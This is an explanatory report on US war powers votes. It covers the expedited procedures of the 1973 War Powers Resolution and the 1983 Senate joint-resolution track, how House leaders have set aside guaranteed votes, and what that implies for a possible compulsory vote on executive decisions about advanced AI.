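# Guaranteed votes on war powers in Congress, how House leaders have blocked them, and what this means for votes on AI decisions

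## How a measure reaches a vote in Congress

The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 United States law, limits how long a President may keep armed forces in combat without the approval of Congress. It also gives individual members a way to force a vote on bringing those forces home, and Congress added a second way in 1983. Both are expedited procedures, which are rules, usually in a statute, that let a particular kind of measure reach a vote faster than normal and without the consent of the chamber's leaders. Congress has created other expedited procedures for trade agreements, Medicare and the closing of military bases.

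In 2018, House leaders used ordinary floor rules to remove the guarantee for resolutions on the war in Yemen, and later majorities have removed it again or stopped its deadlines from running. Anyone who wants a new law with a compulsory vote, such as one requiring Congress to ratify executive decisions about advanced AI, therefore needs to know who could stop that vote and what they would lose by doing so. This section begins with how measures reach the floor when no statute guarantees them a vote.

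### Who decides what the House votes on

The House has 435 members. In practice the party with a majority of the seats chooses the Speaker, who presides over the chamber and leads that party. The majority leader ranks next and manages the floor schedule. Members introduce thousands of bills and resolutions a year, far more than the House could debate, so standing committees make the first selection. A bill normally goes no further unless a committee reports it, meaning that the committee sends it back to the full House with a recommendation.

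House rules set a daily order of business, but members seldom follow it. According to Oleszek's *Special Rules in the House of Representatives* (2024), written for the research service that advises Congress, on most days members complete the prayer, the approval of the journal and the pledge of allegiance, then replace the rest with a schedule that the majority party supports. A measure can interrupt the daily order only if it has privilege, which is the right to come up on the floor ahead of other business without the leadership scheduling it. General appropriations bills, which fund the government, have privilege under the standing rules. Most bills do not and must get it from a special rule.

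A special rule is a House resolution, drafted by the Rules Committee and adopted by majority vote, that sets the terms for considering a bill. Oleszek's example is H.Res. 260 of March 2023, the rule for a large energy bill, the Lower Energy Costs Act. It made the bill privileged, let the Speaker choose when to take it up, and allotted seven hours of general debate instead of the usual one. It also waived all points of order (members' objections that the chamber is breaking its own rules) against the bill. Oleszek adds in a footnote that a special rule can also waive statutory procedural requirements, such as those in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. This matters here because an expedited procedure is itself a statutory procedural requirement.

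Members call the Rules Committee "The Speaker's Committee" because the Speaker uses it to keep control of the floor, according to the committee's web page, *The Committee*. The majority party has held nine of the committee's thirteen seats since the late 1970s, a much larger share than its usual share of House seats. The Speaker nominates the majority's members, and the party's other representatives must approve them.

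The committee only proposes special rules, and the House sets its own agenda case by case, by majority vote, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, the official guide to its precedents. Special rules almost always pass, usually on party lines. But the minority party normally votes against them as a bloc, so when the Speaker's majority is thin, a handful of its members can defeat a rule. Huder (2026), in *The Struggles of Speaker Johnson*, counts a record number of failed special rules under Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker. In July 2026 a group of Johnson's own members, in a dispute over an elections bill, shut down the floor until the House adopted a rule on July 14, as Bullis reported in *Mike Johnson breaks through GOP blockade to reopen House floor* (2026).

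### Why a majority is not enough

Suppose 230 members favor a bill, including 30 from the majority party, whose leaders oppose it. The bill would pass if it reached the floor, but it probably won't get there, because the committee can decline to act on it and the Rules Committee can decline to write a rule for it. To force a vote, the 30 would have to defy their leaders on procedure as well as policy, which is harder. Davis (2003), in *Legislative Procedures and the Legislative Agenda in the House of Representatives*, observes that parties most expect loyalty, and are most likely to get it, on organizational and procedural votes. A member can support a bill in public and still vote for a rule that blocks it, and few voters at home will notice.

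The way round the leaders is discharge: taking a measure away from a committee that has not reported it, so that the full chamber can consider it. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The measure must have been with the committee for 30 legislative days. A legislative day runs from the moment the House convenes until it adjourns, so only days on which the House meets count, and 30 of them can take months.
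2. A member files a petition, and 218 members, a majority of the whole House, must sign it. The clerk publishes their names.
3. After seven more legislative days, any signer may announce an intention to offer the motion to discharge. The Speaker must then find a time for it within two legislative days.
4. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes. If it passes, a signer can move at once to take up the measure.

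Members may also petition to discharge the Rules Committee from considering a special rule they wrote themselves, which lets them set the terms of debate. The committee has only seven legislative days to act on such a rule. Thomas Massie, a Republican, took this route in 2025 with a rule that had been referred to the committee on July 15 (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, *Discharge Petition No. 9*, 2025).

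In 2015 supporters of the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances exports, used a petition to discharge a special rule for a bill to renew it. The House passed the bill the next day by 313 to 118, yet it had taken a petition to get it to the floor. An immigration petition in 2018 stopped at 216 signatures, two fewer than it needed. The Rules Committee then brought out the same bill under its own rule, and the House defeated it. Leaders who see a petition coming can usually act first in this way and choose the terms of the vote.

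The Congressional Research Service counted only two discharge petitions that reached 218 signatures between 1995 and January 2023. Successful petitions have since become more common, and Huder credits the House under Johnson with the modern record. *Democrats exercise a House floor power grab amid small margins* (Green, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Democrats, then in the minority, were about to force three floor votes in a single week. Narrow majorities make discharge easier because only a few members of the majority party need to defect. But the process is still slow, and those members must publicly sign against their own leaders.

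Leaders can stop an ordinary bill by doing nothing. When an expedited procedure makes a measure privileged, they have to win a vote to stop it, either on the measure itself or on a special rule that removes its privilege.

### The Senate and its 60 votes

The Senate has 100 members and no equivalent of the Rules Committee's special rules, and the obstacle there is debate. A senator who seeks recognition when nobody else is speaking normally has a right to the floor and may talk for as long as he or she likes. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that a simple majority has no motion it can use to end debate and pass a bill. It can vote to table a bill, but that kills it. Blocking a measure by keeping it from a vote is called a filibuster. Most bills can be filibustered twice, because senators can debate both the motion to proceed, by which the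 Senate takes up a bill, and the bill itself.

The Senate can end debate through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session after that, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration may follow. A bill's supporters may have to do this twice, first on the motion to proceed and then on the bill. According to the Senate's own history of the practice, the present threshold dates from 1975; before then, cloture took two-thirds of those voting. Senators rarely hold the floor for hours any more. An objection is enough to make the majority seek 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support.

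Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Nominations now need only a simple majority, as do budget reconciliation bills, a class of tax and spending measures with strict limits on their contents. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, but will still need four Republicans to pass most bills, as Greene (2026) notes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* A simple majority could abolish the 60-vote rule by setting a new precedent, a step known as the nuclear option. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, thinks a showdown over the rule is unlikely before the 2028 election, since President Trump could veto most of what the Democrats passed anyway.

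Expedited procedures avoid the filibuster by making the motion to proceed non-debatable, so that the Senate votes on it at once, and by capping the hours of debate on the measure itself. No cloture vote is needed, so 51 senators can pass the measure. A guaranteed vote therefore mostly protects a majority from a minority in the Senate, while in the House it protects members from the majority party's leaders, who have more ways to remove the guarantee.

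### Bills and three kinds of resolution

Congress acts through bills and resolutions, and the form determines whether a measure goes to the President. A simple resolution, such as H.Res. 260, the energy rule, passes one chamber and governs only that chamber's affairs. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the President or have the force of law. Under the War Powers Resolution, members use this form to direct the President to remove forces from hostilities. A joint resolution goes to the President like a bill, and becomes law if the President signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. In 2019, both chambers passed S.J.Res. 7, a joint resolution to withdraw US forces from the war in Yemen, but the President vetoed it.

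### The War Powers Resolution in outline

Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto on November 7, 1973, after years in which Presidents had fought in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia without what many members considered valid authority. Despite its name, it is a statute. Journalists also use "war powers resolutions" for the individual measures that members introduce under it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) warns against confusing the two.

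The law first requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The House committee that drafted this language wanted the President to ask members for advice while the decision was still open, not just brief them. A President who does not consult Congress faces no automatic consequence.

Section 4(a)(1) of the U.S. Congress' *War Powers Resolution* (1973) then requires the President to send both chambers a written report within 48 hours after forces enter hostilities, or a situation where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The report must cover the reasons for the deployment, its legal authority and its likely scope and duration. Sections 4(a)(2) and 4(a)(3) require reports on certain other deployments, such as the arrival of combat-equipped troops in a foreign country.

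Section 5(b) sets a time limit only for actual or imminent hostilities. The limit is 60 calendar days from the date of the President's report or its due date, whichever is earlier. The President must then end the operation unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the use of force, extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the country. The President can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the safety of the troops requires it while they withdraw.

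This rule is strong as written, because the operation has to stop if Congress does nothing, but Presidents have avoided triggering it. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only one cited section 4(a)(1). That report concerned the *Mayaguez*, a ship seized in 1975, and the fighting was over by the time President Ford sent it. The clock also runs from the day a section 4(a)(1) report was due, whatever the President cites, but the statute does not define "hostilities", so whether one was due is open to dispute.

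The law provides for two kinds of vote. One is on authorizing the use of force, and its timetable in section 6 is counted back from the 60-day limit. If the President reports on day 0, a member must introduce the authorization by day 30 and the committee must report it by day 36. The first chamber votes within three days. The second chamber's committee has until day 46, any committee that reconciles the two versions has until day 56, and both chambers must finish by day 60. Congress has never used this timetable in full. It has passed four authorizations since 1973, and the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025) finds that both chambers typically moved faster than the law requires and by other means. Leaders who want a vote can hold one without using the statute, as they did for Iraq in 2002, when the House adopted a special rule with 17 hours of debate.

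The other vote is on directing withdrawal. The guarantee matters here because the leaders of a President's own party will rarely want to hold this vote. Section 5(c) lets Congress order the removal of forces at any time by concurrent resolution, on a timetable in section 7. After the Supreme Court cast doubt on such resolutions in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress added a procedure for joint resolutions, but only in the Senate. The 60-day limit still requires the President to stop if Congress doesn't vote on an authorization, but without a vote on withdrawal, the resolution fails and the forces stay unless that limit removes them.

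In 1973, Congress also let a majority of either chamber set aside the deadlines in both timetables by a recorded vote. The committee deadline in section 6 applies "unless such House shall otherwise determine by the yeas and nays", and section 7 has the same words.

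## The 1973 procedure for concurrent resolutions

Any member of either chamber can start the section 7 timetable by introducing a section 5(c) resolution, whether or not the President has sent Congress a report. The procedure applies only if US forces are in hostilities abroad and Congress has not declared war or authorized the fighting by statute.

### The text of section 7

Section 7 (50 U.S.C. 1546) takes up less than a page in GovInfo's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, an official compilation of laws that set procedures for Congress.

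Under section 7(a), the resolution goes to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs or the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee has 15 calendar days to report "one such concurrent resolution" with its recommendations. If several members have introduced resolutions on the same war, the committee apparently complies by reporting just one. It can recommend that members vote no.

Under section 7(b), a resolution that the committee has reported "shall become the pending business" of the chamber, which must vote on it within three calendar days. In the Senate, supporters and opponents each get half of the debate time.

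Under section 7(c), the other chamber then repeats these steps, with another 15 days for its committee and another three for the vote. If the two chambers pass different texts, section 7(d) requires them to "promptly" appoint members, called conferees, to a temporary conference committee that negotiates a single text. The conferees have six calendar days to file a report, and both chambers must vote on it within another six. If the conferees cannot agree within 48 hours, they must report their disagreement.

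Because the law sets its deadlines in calendar days, weekends and days without a session count toward them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in June 1973 allowed three legislative days for the floor vote, so a chamber could have delayed the vote by not meeting.

### A worked calendar

Suppose a representative introduces a resolution on Monday, March 1, 2027, and both chambers use every day the procedure allows. The table counts the day of introduction as day 1, as does the calendar in the House Rules Committee Republicans' 2010 guide, *"Fast-Track" Under the War Powers Resolution*.

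| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, March 1 | A member introduces the resolution and the House refers it to committee |
| 15 | Monday, March 15 | Last day for the House committee to report |
| 16 | Tuesday, March 16 | If it has not reported, members can move to discharge it |
| 18 | Thursday, March 18 | Last day for the House to vote |
| 19 | Friday, March 19 | The Senate refers the resolution to its committee |
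| 33 | Friday, April 2 | Last day for the Senate committee to report |
| 36 | Monday, April 5 | Last day for the Senate to vote |
| 42 | Sunday, April 11 | If the texts differ, last day for the conference report |
| 48 | Saturday, April 17 | Last day for both chambers to vote on that report |

The first chamber therefore has 18 days, both chambers together have 36, and a conference brings the total to 48. If a member introduced the resolution on the day the fighting began, Congress would finish before the 60-day limit in section 5(b) ran out.

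These dates can slip without anyone breaking a rule. The discharge motion becomes available on the next legislative day after the committee's deadline, so if the House is not sitting on March 16, members have to wait to make the motion. The law sets no deadline for sending a resolution from one chamber to the other, and "promptly" is open to interpretation. The House has also adopted a rule that excludes some recess days from the count. However, no conference is needed if the second chamber accepts the first chamber's text unchanged.

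### How section 6 differs

Under section 7, the committee always has 15 days from the day a member introduces the resolution. Section 6, the procedure for authorizing force, counts back from the 60-day limit, so its committee can have between six and 36 days, depending on when a member introduces the authorization. Any dispute about when hostilities began makes every section 6 deadline uncertain. A section 7 resolution also requires hostilities, but its deadlines don't depend on when they began. Another difference is that the President can veto a section 6 measure.

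### What the law leaves out

Section 7 sets deadlines but few other rules. It does not specify what happens if a committee fails to report, or who may bring the resolution to the floor once it is "pending business". It sets no total time for debate and doesn't mention amendments. It also does not prescribe the wording of the resolution, although more recent expedited procedures usually do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two chambers have filled these gaps differently.

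Once the committee's 15 days have run out, any House member may offer a privileged motion to discharge it. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes, split between a supporter and an opponent, and then votes. The 20-minute limit comes from the House's ordinary discharge rule, but the member needs no petition. This is close to what the drafters intended. In its June 1973 report, reprinted with the House of Representatives' *War Powers* (1973), the Foreign Affairs Committee said it wanted to give these measures privileged status and to approximate the procedure that follows a discharge petition.

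If the committee does not report the resolution, a House member is guaranteed only a vote on the motion to discharge it. If that motion fails, the resolution stays in committee and the House never votes on it. If the motion succeeds, a member can use another privileged motion to bring up the resolution.

What happens next is less clear. The 2010 Republican guide says the House would presumably debate the resolution under its one-hour rule, with members taking turns until the time ran out or the House voted to end debate, but adds that the House had never had to decide the question. Speaking in 1999 about a declaration of war that came up under section 6, the chair of the Rules Committee instead expected no general debate and an "open but clearly unfocused amendment process". The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that a member could move the House into the Committee of the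 Whole, in which all members sit under looser rules and amend a bill at length. Under either procedure, House rules require amendments to be germane, or relevant to the measure.

In the Senate, if the Foreign Relations Committee misses its deadline, the measure is automatically discharged, without a motion, and becomes the Senate's pending business. The Senate has interpreted the three-day limit as 72 hours from that moment, whether or not senators spend that time debating the measure. Each chamber handles the similar 15-day deadline in the National Emergencies Act the same way, with a privileged motion in the House and automatic discharge in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*.

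The Senate's reading goes back to a 1987 case under section 6. US warships were protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, and senators introduced S.J.Res. 217 to authorize the use of force there. The committee missed its deadline, and on November 30 the Senate treated the committee as discharged. The measure should have become pending business at once. Instead, senators agreed by unanimous consent (nobody objected) to put it on the calendar, where the majority leader could call it up at any time.

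Four days later a senator raised a point of order, arguing that the measure did not qualify for the fast procedure because the Senate had never determined that US forces were in hostilities. The presiding officer left the question to the Senate, which agreed with the senator by voice vote. In June 1988 the Senate upheld a similar objection to another authorization, S.J.Res. 305, by 54 to 31, and sent the measure back to committee. The Senate had declared in advance that such rulings would set no precedent. Still, a majority that did not want to vote on the Gulf operation had avoided doing so by denying that there were hostilities. A majority could avoid a vote under section 7 in the same way, because the section applies only when there are hostilities and does not specify who decides whether there are.

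The Senate's automatic discharge also may not apply to section 5(c) resolutions. By June 2025 the Foreign Relations Committee had received four of them, and none had been automatically discharged after 15 days, though there was a possible reason each time. The House adopted a resolution on Somalia in 1993, but a day after it reached the committee, President Clinton signed a law authorizing the operation, which probably ended the resolution's right to a fast vote. A 2014 resolution on Iraq told the President not to "deploy or maintain" forces there and did not use the word "remove". In 2020 the committee refused to treat two resolutions on Iran as privileged because they told the President to "terminate" the use of force rather than "remove" forces. The committee's senior Democrat, Robert Menendez, disputed this interpretation. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the section 7 procedures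 generally remain in effect in both chambers in 2026.

The law also has no penalty for missing a deadline. If a committee is late, it loses control of the resolution, but only because each chamber has chosen to read the law that way. If a chamber fails to vote within three days, the law imposes no consequence. The procedure is even weaker at the conference stage, where a chamber that does not want a final vote can amend the other's resolution and then decline to appoint conferees. The law provides no way to make it appoint them. The chambers could also settle their differences by sending amendments back and forth, but section 7 has no timetable for that.

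Two members of the House committee, John Buchanan and Charles Whalen, wanted to require more. In 1973 they proposed that Congress "shall either approve, ratify, confirm, and authorize" a military action within 120 days of the President's report or disapprove it, in which case the President would have to stop. They thought that when thousands of Americans might die, every member should have to vote yes or no. But their draft had no provision for what would happen if Congress did neither.

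### "Unless such House shall otherwise determine"

A chamber can vote, by recorded vote, to set aside the committee's 15-day deadline, the three-day limit in section 7(b) and the deadlines for the second chamber's steps in 7(c). It does not need the consent of the other chamber or the President, and it does not have to give a reason. It cannot set aside the conference deadlines in 7(d) this way.

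To "otherwise determine" could mean only choosing a different deadline, such as 30 days instead of 15, or it could also mean deciding that there will be no deadline, and so no guaranteed vote. The conference report of October 1973, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final text, gives some support to the wider reading because it describes the added words as letting each chamber "change the procedures". The 2010 Republican guide treats the committee exception as a way to allow more time, but it describes the floor exception as a power to vote for "an alternative procedure". The House acted on the wider reading in 2018, when its leaders stopped section 7 from applying to resolutions on Yemen.

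The House of Representatives conference report does not explain why the negotiators wanted the exception, but the earlier drafts show how it got there. Under the Senate's bill, S. 440, a measure went straight to the floor unless the chamber decided otherwise by a recorded vote (the "yeas and nays"). A measure that had already passed the other chamber would spend at most a day in committee, according to the summary in Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 303*. The House bill sent measures to committee first and had the exception only for the floor vote. The negotiators kept the House's committee stage and added the exception to it. As a result, a chamber that would have needed a recorded vote under the Senate bill to give its committee any time to study a measure now gives it 15 days automatically, and can use a recorded vote to give it as long as the majority likes.

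The House committee's report suggests that the drafters were worried about filibusters. The committee called the timetables an "antifilibuster" provision. It conceded that filibusters are mainly a problem in the Senate, but argued that the timetables would also help the House by giving it enough time to deal with whatever the Senate sent over. Four Republicans on the committee, led by Peter Frelinghuysen, objected to setting "rigid procedures where, in fact, flexibility is required". They asked, for example, whether a committee deadline still running when one Congress ended would bind the next. The negotiators may have added the exception to meet complaints like these, but nothing in the conference report confirms this.

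The exception does not help a filibuster, because only a majority can use it. But it does not protect House members when their own majority leaders block a vote, and the 1973 reports do not discuss that problem.

A majority willing to set the deadline aside might not have defeated the resolution itself. As with special rules, a member who would find it awkward to vote against ending a war can vote to postpone the question. The recorded vote was presumably meant to make this uncomfortable, but it does so only if voters understand that a vote on the deadline was in effect a vote about the war.

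### Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo

The House tested section 7 in 1993. On October 22, Benjamin Gilman, a Republican, introduced H.Con.Res. 170, which directed President Clinton to remove US forces from Somalia by January 31, 1994. The Foreign Affairs Committee reported the resolution on November 5, the fifteenth day. The committee moved the deadline to March 31, the date by which Clinton had already agreed to withdraw (Grimmett 2010, *The War Powers Resolution*). It knew of the constitutional doubts about section 5(c), but thought that individual members and committees should not decide such questions for themselves.

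The House had by then agreed by unanimous consent to take an extra day for the floor vote. Section 7 describes a recorded vote for this, but the difference hardly mattered because nobody objected. The House then adopted a special rule, H.Res. 293, which set the terms of debate and restricted the use of the War Powers Resolution's fast procedures for the rest of the year. The House thus limited section 7 by special rule in the same month that it first adopted a resolution under that section, 25 years before the Yemen votes.

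In 1998 Tom Campbell, a California Republican, introduced a similar resolution on Bosnia. The committee reported it to the House, which agreed by unanimous consent to postpone debate to a fixed date, limit it to two hours, and allow no amendments. The resolution failed 193 to 225.

Campbell tried again a year later. On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Albanian population in Kosovo. Congress had not authorized the US part in the campaign. Campbell introduced two measures, so that the House would have to face both possible answers. H.Con.Res. 82, under section 5(c), directed the President to withdraw. H.J.Res. 44, under section 5(b), declared war. The committee reported both, and the leadership could not simply leave them there. On April 28 the House adopted a special rule, H.Res. 151, that replaced the statutory steps, and it then voted on Campbell's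 two measures and two others:

| Measure | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw US forces (H.Con.Res. 82) | 139 | 290 | Failed |
| Declare war on Yugoslavia (H.J.Res. 44) | 2 | 427 | Failed |
| Authorize the air campaign (S.Con.Res. 21) | 213 | 213 | Failed on a tie |
| Bar funds for ground troops unless Congress authorized them (H.R. 1569) | 249 | 180 | Passed |

The House had refused to end the war, to declare it or to approve it, and the bombing went on until June. Campbell and other members sued to make the President comply with the War Powers Resolution, and lost. But section 7 had worked as a way of getting a vote, because one member, without the leadership's support, had made the House go on record about the war five weeks after it started.

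In all three cases, the House wrote terms of debate for the occasion. The 2010 Republican guide states that the House had done this for every section 5(c) resolution up to then, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that the practice was still routine. In 2015, for example, the House agreed by unanimous consent that the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee could call up a resolution on Iraq and Syria at any time, with two hours of debate. The House has done the same with section 6. In 1983, according to GovInfo, it adopted a special rule for an authorization for US peacekeepers in Lebanon that the Foreign Affairs Committee had reported.

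The sponsor and the House leaders both have reasons to negotiate. The statutory procedure is vague, and a sponsor who relies on it risks losing the discharge motion or getting a short and chaotic debate. A negotiated order gives the sponsor a date, a fixed amount of time and a vote on the resolution itself. It lets the leaders keep out unwelcome amendments and choose a convenient day. The sponsor has bargaining power only because he or she can still make the privileged motion if the talks fail. The leaders can adopt a special rule without the sponsor's agreement, however, if they have a majority.

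### How often the House has used it

Members have introduced section 5(c) resolutions in every Congress for the past 30 years, and most never reached the floor. Between 1993 and 2023 the House voted on at least twelve:

| Date | Subject | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Somalia | Adopted |
| March 1998 | Bosnia | Failed, 193–225 |
| April 1999 | Yugoslavia | Failed, 139–290 |
| March 2010 | Afghanistan | Failed, 65–356 |
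| July 2010 | Pakistan | Failed, 38–372 |
| March 2011 | Afghanistan | Failed, 93–321 |
| June 2011 | Libya | Failed, 148–265 |
| July 2014 | Iraq | Adopted, 370–40 |
| June 2015 | Iraq and Syria | Failed, 139–288 |
| January 2020 | Iran | Adopted, 224–194 |
| March 2023 | Syria | Failed, 103–321 |
| April 2023 | Somalia | Failed, 102–321 |

Most of these votes were not close. Members used section 7 more to force a debate and a recorded vote on a war than to win, and several of the resolutions concerned operations that the leaders of both parties supported. A majority has a strong reason to block a guaranteed vote only when the resolution might pass, so it had little reason to do so in those cases.

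None of the three that the House adopted passed the Senate either. The Senate first adopted a section 5(c) resolution in June 2026, when it approved one on Iran by 50 to 48 after the House had passed it by 215 to 208 (Roll Call, *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran*, 2026). Until then, senators who wanted a vote on withdrawal used joint resolutions.

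## The 1983 procedure for joint resolutions

In June 1983 the Supreme Court decided an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, on grounds that also seemed to rule out section 5(c) resolutions. Congress responded that November with a second procedure, for joint resolutions. This procedure created a fast track only in the Senate, so since 1983 senators have been able to force votes on withdrawal mainly through joint resolutions, and representatives mainly through section 5(c) resolutions.

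### INS v. Chadha

Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation under a law that allowed this in cases of hardship. The same law let either chamber of Congress cancel a suspension by passing a resolution, and in 1975 the House cancelled Chadha's. This kind of provision is called a legislative veto. It lets Congress overrule particular uses of a power it has given the executive branch by statute, without passing another law.

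The Court struck the provision down on June 23, 1983. It held that a measure changing someone's legal rights or duties is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and present it to the President to sign or veto. The House had acted alone. On July 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution: Concepts and Practice* (2019), the Court also affirmed a ruling against a law that let the two chambers together disapprove an executive action by concurrent resolution. This second decision cast more doubt on section 5(c), whose resolutions also pass both chambers without going to the President. Justice Byron White, who dissented in *Chadha*, had already listed section 5(c) among the provisions he thought that decision would invalidate.

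No court has ruled on section 5(c) itself, and some lawyers think it is still valid. They argue that the War Powers Resolution differs from the laws the Court struck down because it does not delegate any power. In *Chadha*, Congress had given the Attorney General a power and was trying to control how he used it. By contrast, section 8(d) states that nothing in the War Powers Resolution grants the President any authority to use force that he would not otherwise have had. On this view, a President who fights without authorization is using a power that belongs to Congress, and a concurrent resolution only confirms that Congress has not given him that power.

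This argument is strongest for a long war that the President chose to start. It is weaker for the first days after an attack on US forces, when most people accept that the President can respond on his own authority. Section 5(c) applies then too, and a concurrent resolution would create a new duty to withdraw, which the Court said Congress could not do without the President. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, acknowledges that some scholars read *Chadha* narrowly, but reports that the conventional view is against them.

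Members of Congress have mostly acted as if the conventional view were right. The 1993 resolution on Somalia "directs" the President to remove forces, yet its sponsor, Benjamin Gilman, and the Speaker, Thomas Foley, both said that it would not bind him. Others have argued that it hardly matters whether such a resolution is binding, since a President would not keep fighting for long after majorities in both chambers had voted against him, and Congress could cut off the money if he did. But cutting off the money also takes a law, which the President can veto.

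### Why only the Senate got a fast track

In October 1983, the Senate tried to fix section 5(c) directly. Robert Byrd, the Democratic minority leader, offered an amendment to a bill authorizing the State Department's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), the amendment replaced the concurrent resolution in section 5(c) with a joint resolution. The Senate adopted it on October 20. The new joint resolutions would have followed the existing timetable in section 7, which covers both chambers. House members would therefore have had deadlines for committee action and a floor vote on a measure that could become law.

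House and Senate negotiators did not accept this. They left the War Powers Resolution as it was and wrote a separate provision, section 1013 of the State Department act, which became law on November 22 and is now a paragraph in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It covers any joint resolution or bill "introduced in either House" that requires the removal of US forces from hostilities that Congress has not authorized. But it uses the timetable in section 601(b) of a 1976 law on arms exports, which applies only in the Senate. The House handles these measures under its ordinary rules, so they need the leadership's help or a discharge petition to reach a vote.

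Anderson calls the outcome a compromise and attributes its one-sidedness to the Senate's greater interest in fixing the problem *Chadha* had created. The House may also have had its own reasons. Its members still had section 7, and leaving section 5(c) in place avoided conceding that the Court had invalidated it. A House majority that wanted to vote on a joint resolution could always adopt a special rule, but neither that option nor the 1983 law helped members whose leaders opposed the vote.

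Under the two procedures, opponents of a war can win a forced vote in each chamber without passing the same measure in both. The House does not have to vote on a joint resolution passed by the Senate. If the House passes a concurrent resolution, it goes to the Senate, which had never adopted one before 2026.

### The steps in the Senate

The table sets the borrowed procedure beside the Senate's ordinary one.

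| Stage | Ordinary procedure | Section 1013 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | No deadline | 10 days |
| Motion to discharge the committee | Open to a filibuster, so 60 votes | One hour of debate, then a majority vote |
| Motion to proceed | Open to a filibuster, so 60 votes | No debate, immediate majority vote |
| The measure itself | Open to a filibuster, so 60 votes | 10 hours of debate, then a majority vote |
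| Amendments | Usually on any subject | Allowed, but only if germane (since 2018) |
| Overriding a veto | Open to a filibuster, then two-thirds | 20 hours of debate, then two-thirds |

The committee's 10 days, five fewer than under section 7, are days of "continuous session". Weekends and holidays count, and the clock stops only when one or both chambers adjourn for more than three days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the chambers now avoid such adjournments by holding pro forma sessions, brief meetings at which they do little or no business. The clock therefore keeps running during most recesses.

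When the time is up, any senator who favors the measure can move to discharge the committee. Debate on the motion lasts an hour, split equally between the majority and minority leaders or senators they choose. On November 6, 2025, for example, Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, moved to discharge S.J.Res. 90, on Venezuela (Congressional Record, *Directing the Removal of United States Armed Forces from Hostilities*, 2025). Kaine cited section 601(b) of the arms export law as his authority and did not mention the War Powers Resolution. The Senate rejected the motion 49 to 51.

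The law does not limit how many resolutions senators may bring on the same conflict, so Kaine was able to try again two months after that vote. In 2026, seven resolutions on Iran failed before the Senate discharged an eighth. Repeated votes burden the majority, whose members have to defend the same position each time, often as a war grows less popular.

After the committee reports the measure or is discharged, the measure goes on the Senate's calendar, and any senator can move to take it up. In ordinary business, senators leave this motion to the majority leader. Unlike section 7, section 1013 sets no deadline for a final vote. A resolution's supporters need to win separate majority votes to discharge the committee, take up the measure and pass it.

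The 10 hours cover debate on the measure and any related motions and appeals, and the Senate can vote without debate to shorten that time. The limit applies to "debate", not "consideration". Under other expedited procedures, the Senate has taken this to mean that once the time runs out, senators can no longer speak but can keep offering amendments, which the Senate votes on one after another in what senators call a vote-a-rama. The Congressional Research Service thinks the same reading could apply to a war powers measure.

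In practice, senators often agree unanimously to a more orderly procedure. In 2020, for S.J.Res. 68, on hostilities with Iran, they agreed to debate the motion to proceed, although the law allows no debate on it, and set which amendments to consider and when to vote. Opponents bargain for the same reason as in the House.

Section 1013 has almost no rules for how the two chambers settle differences between their texts. If one chamber amends the other's joint resolution, the fast track does not cover what follows, and senators can filibuster again.

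The limit on debating a veto message prevents another filibuster, but overriding the veto still takes two-thirds of each chamber. This is the drawback of moving from concurrent to joint resolutions. Under section 5(c) as Congress wrote it in 1973, simple majorities in both chambers could end a war over the President's objection. Under section 1013, 51 senators can pass a measure that the other 49 oppose, but if the President vetoes it, an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House when all members vote.

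### Yemen and the first full test

The Senate first used section 1013 to pass a resolution in 2018, 35 years after the procedure was created. In 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began fighting the Houthis, an armed movement that had seized Yemen's capital. The United States helped by sharing intelligence and refueling aircraft in flight. In February 2018 Senators Bernie Sanders, Mike Lee and Chris Murphy introduced S.J.Res. 54 to end that help. The Defense Department argued that the law did not apply because refueling other countries' planes did not amount to "hostilities".

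The first attempt failed on March 20, when the Senate voted 55 to 44 to table the motion to discharge. In October, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, and many senators who had supported the Saudi alliance changed their minds. On November 28 the Senate voted 63 to 37 to discharge the committee. It voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution on December 12 and passed it 56 to 41 the next day.

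Support had shrunk at each step. If the bill had followed the ordinary procedure, its supporters would have needed 60 votes to end debate before the final vote, and the 56 who voted for it would not have been enough. The same is true of the two other resolutions that the Senate passed under section 1013 before 2026:

| Measure | Subject | Senate | House | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.J.Res. 54 (2018) | Yemen | 56–41 | No vote | Expired with the Congress |
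| S.J.Res. 7 (2019) | Yemen | 54–46 | 247–175 | Vetoed; Senate failed to override, 53–45 |
| S.J.Res. 68 (2020) | Iran | 55–45 | 227–186 | Vetoed; Senate failed to override, 49–44 |

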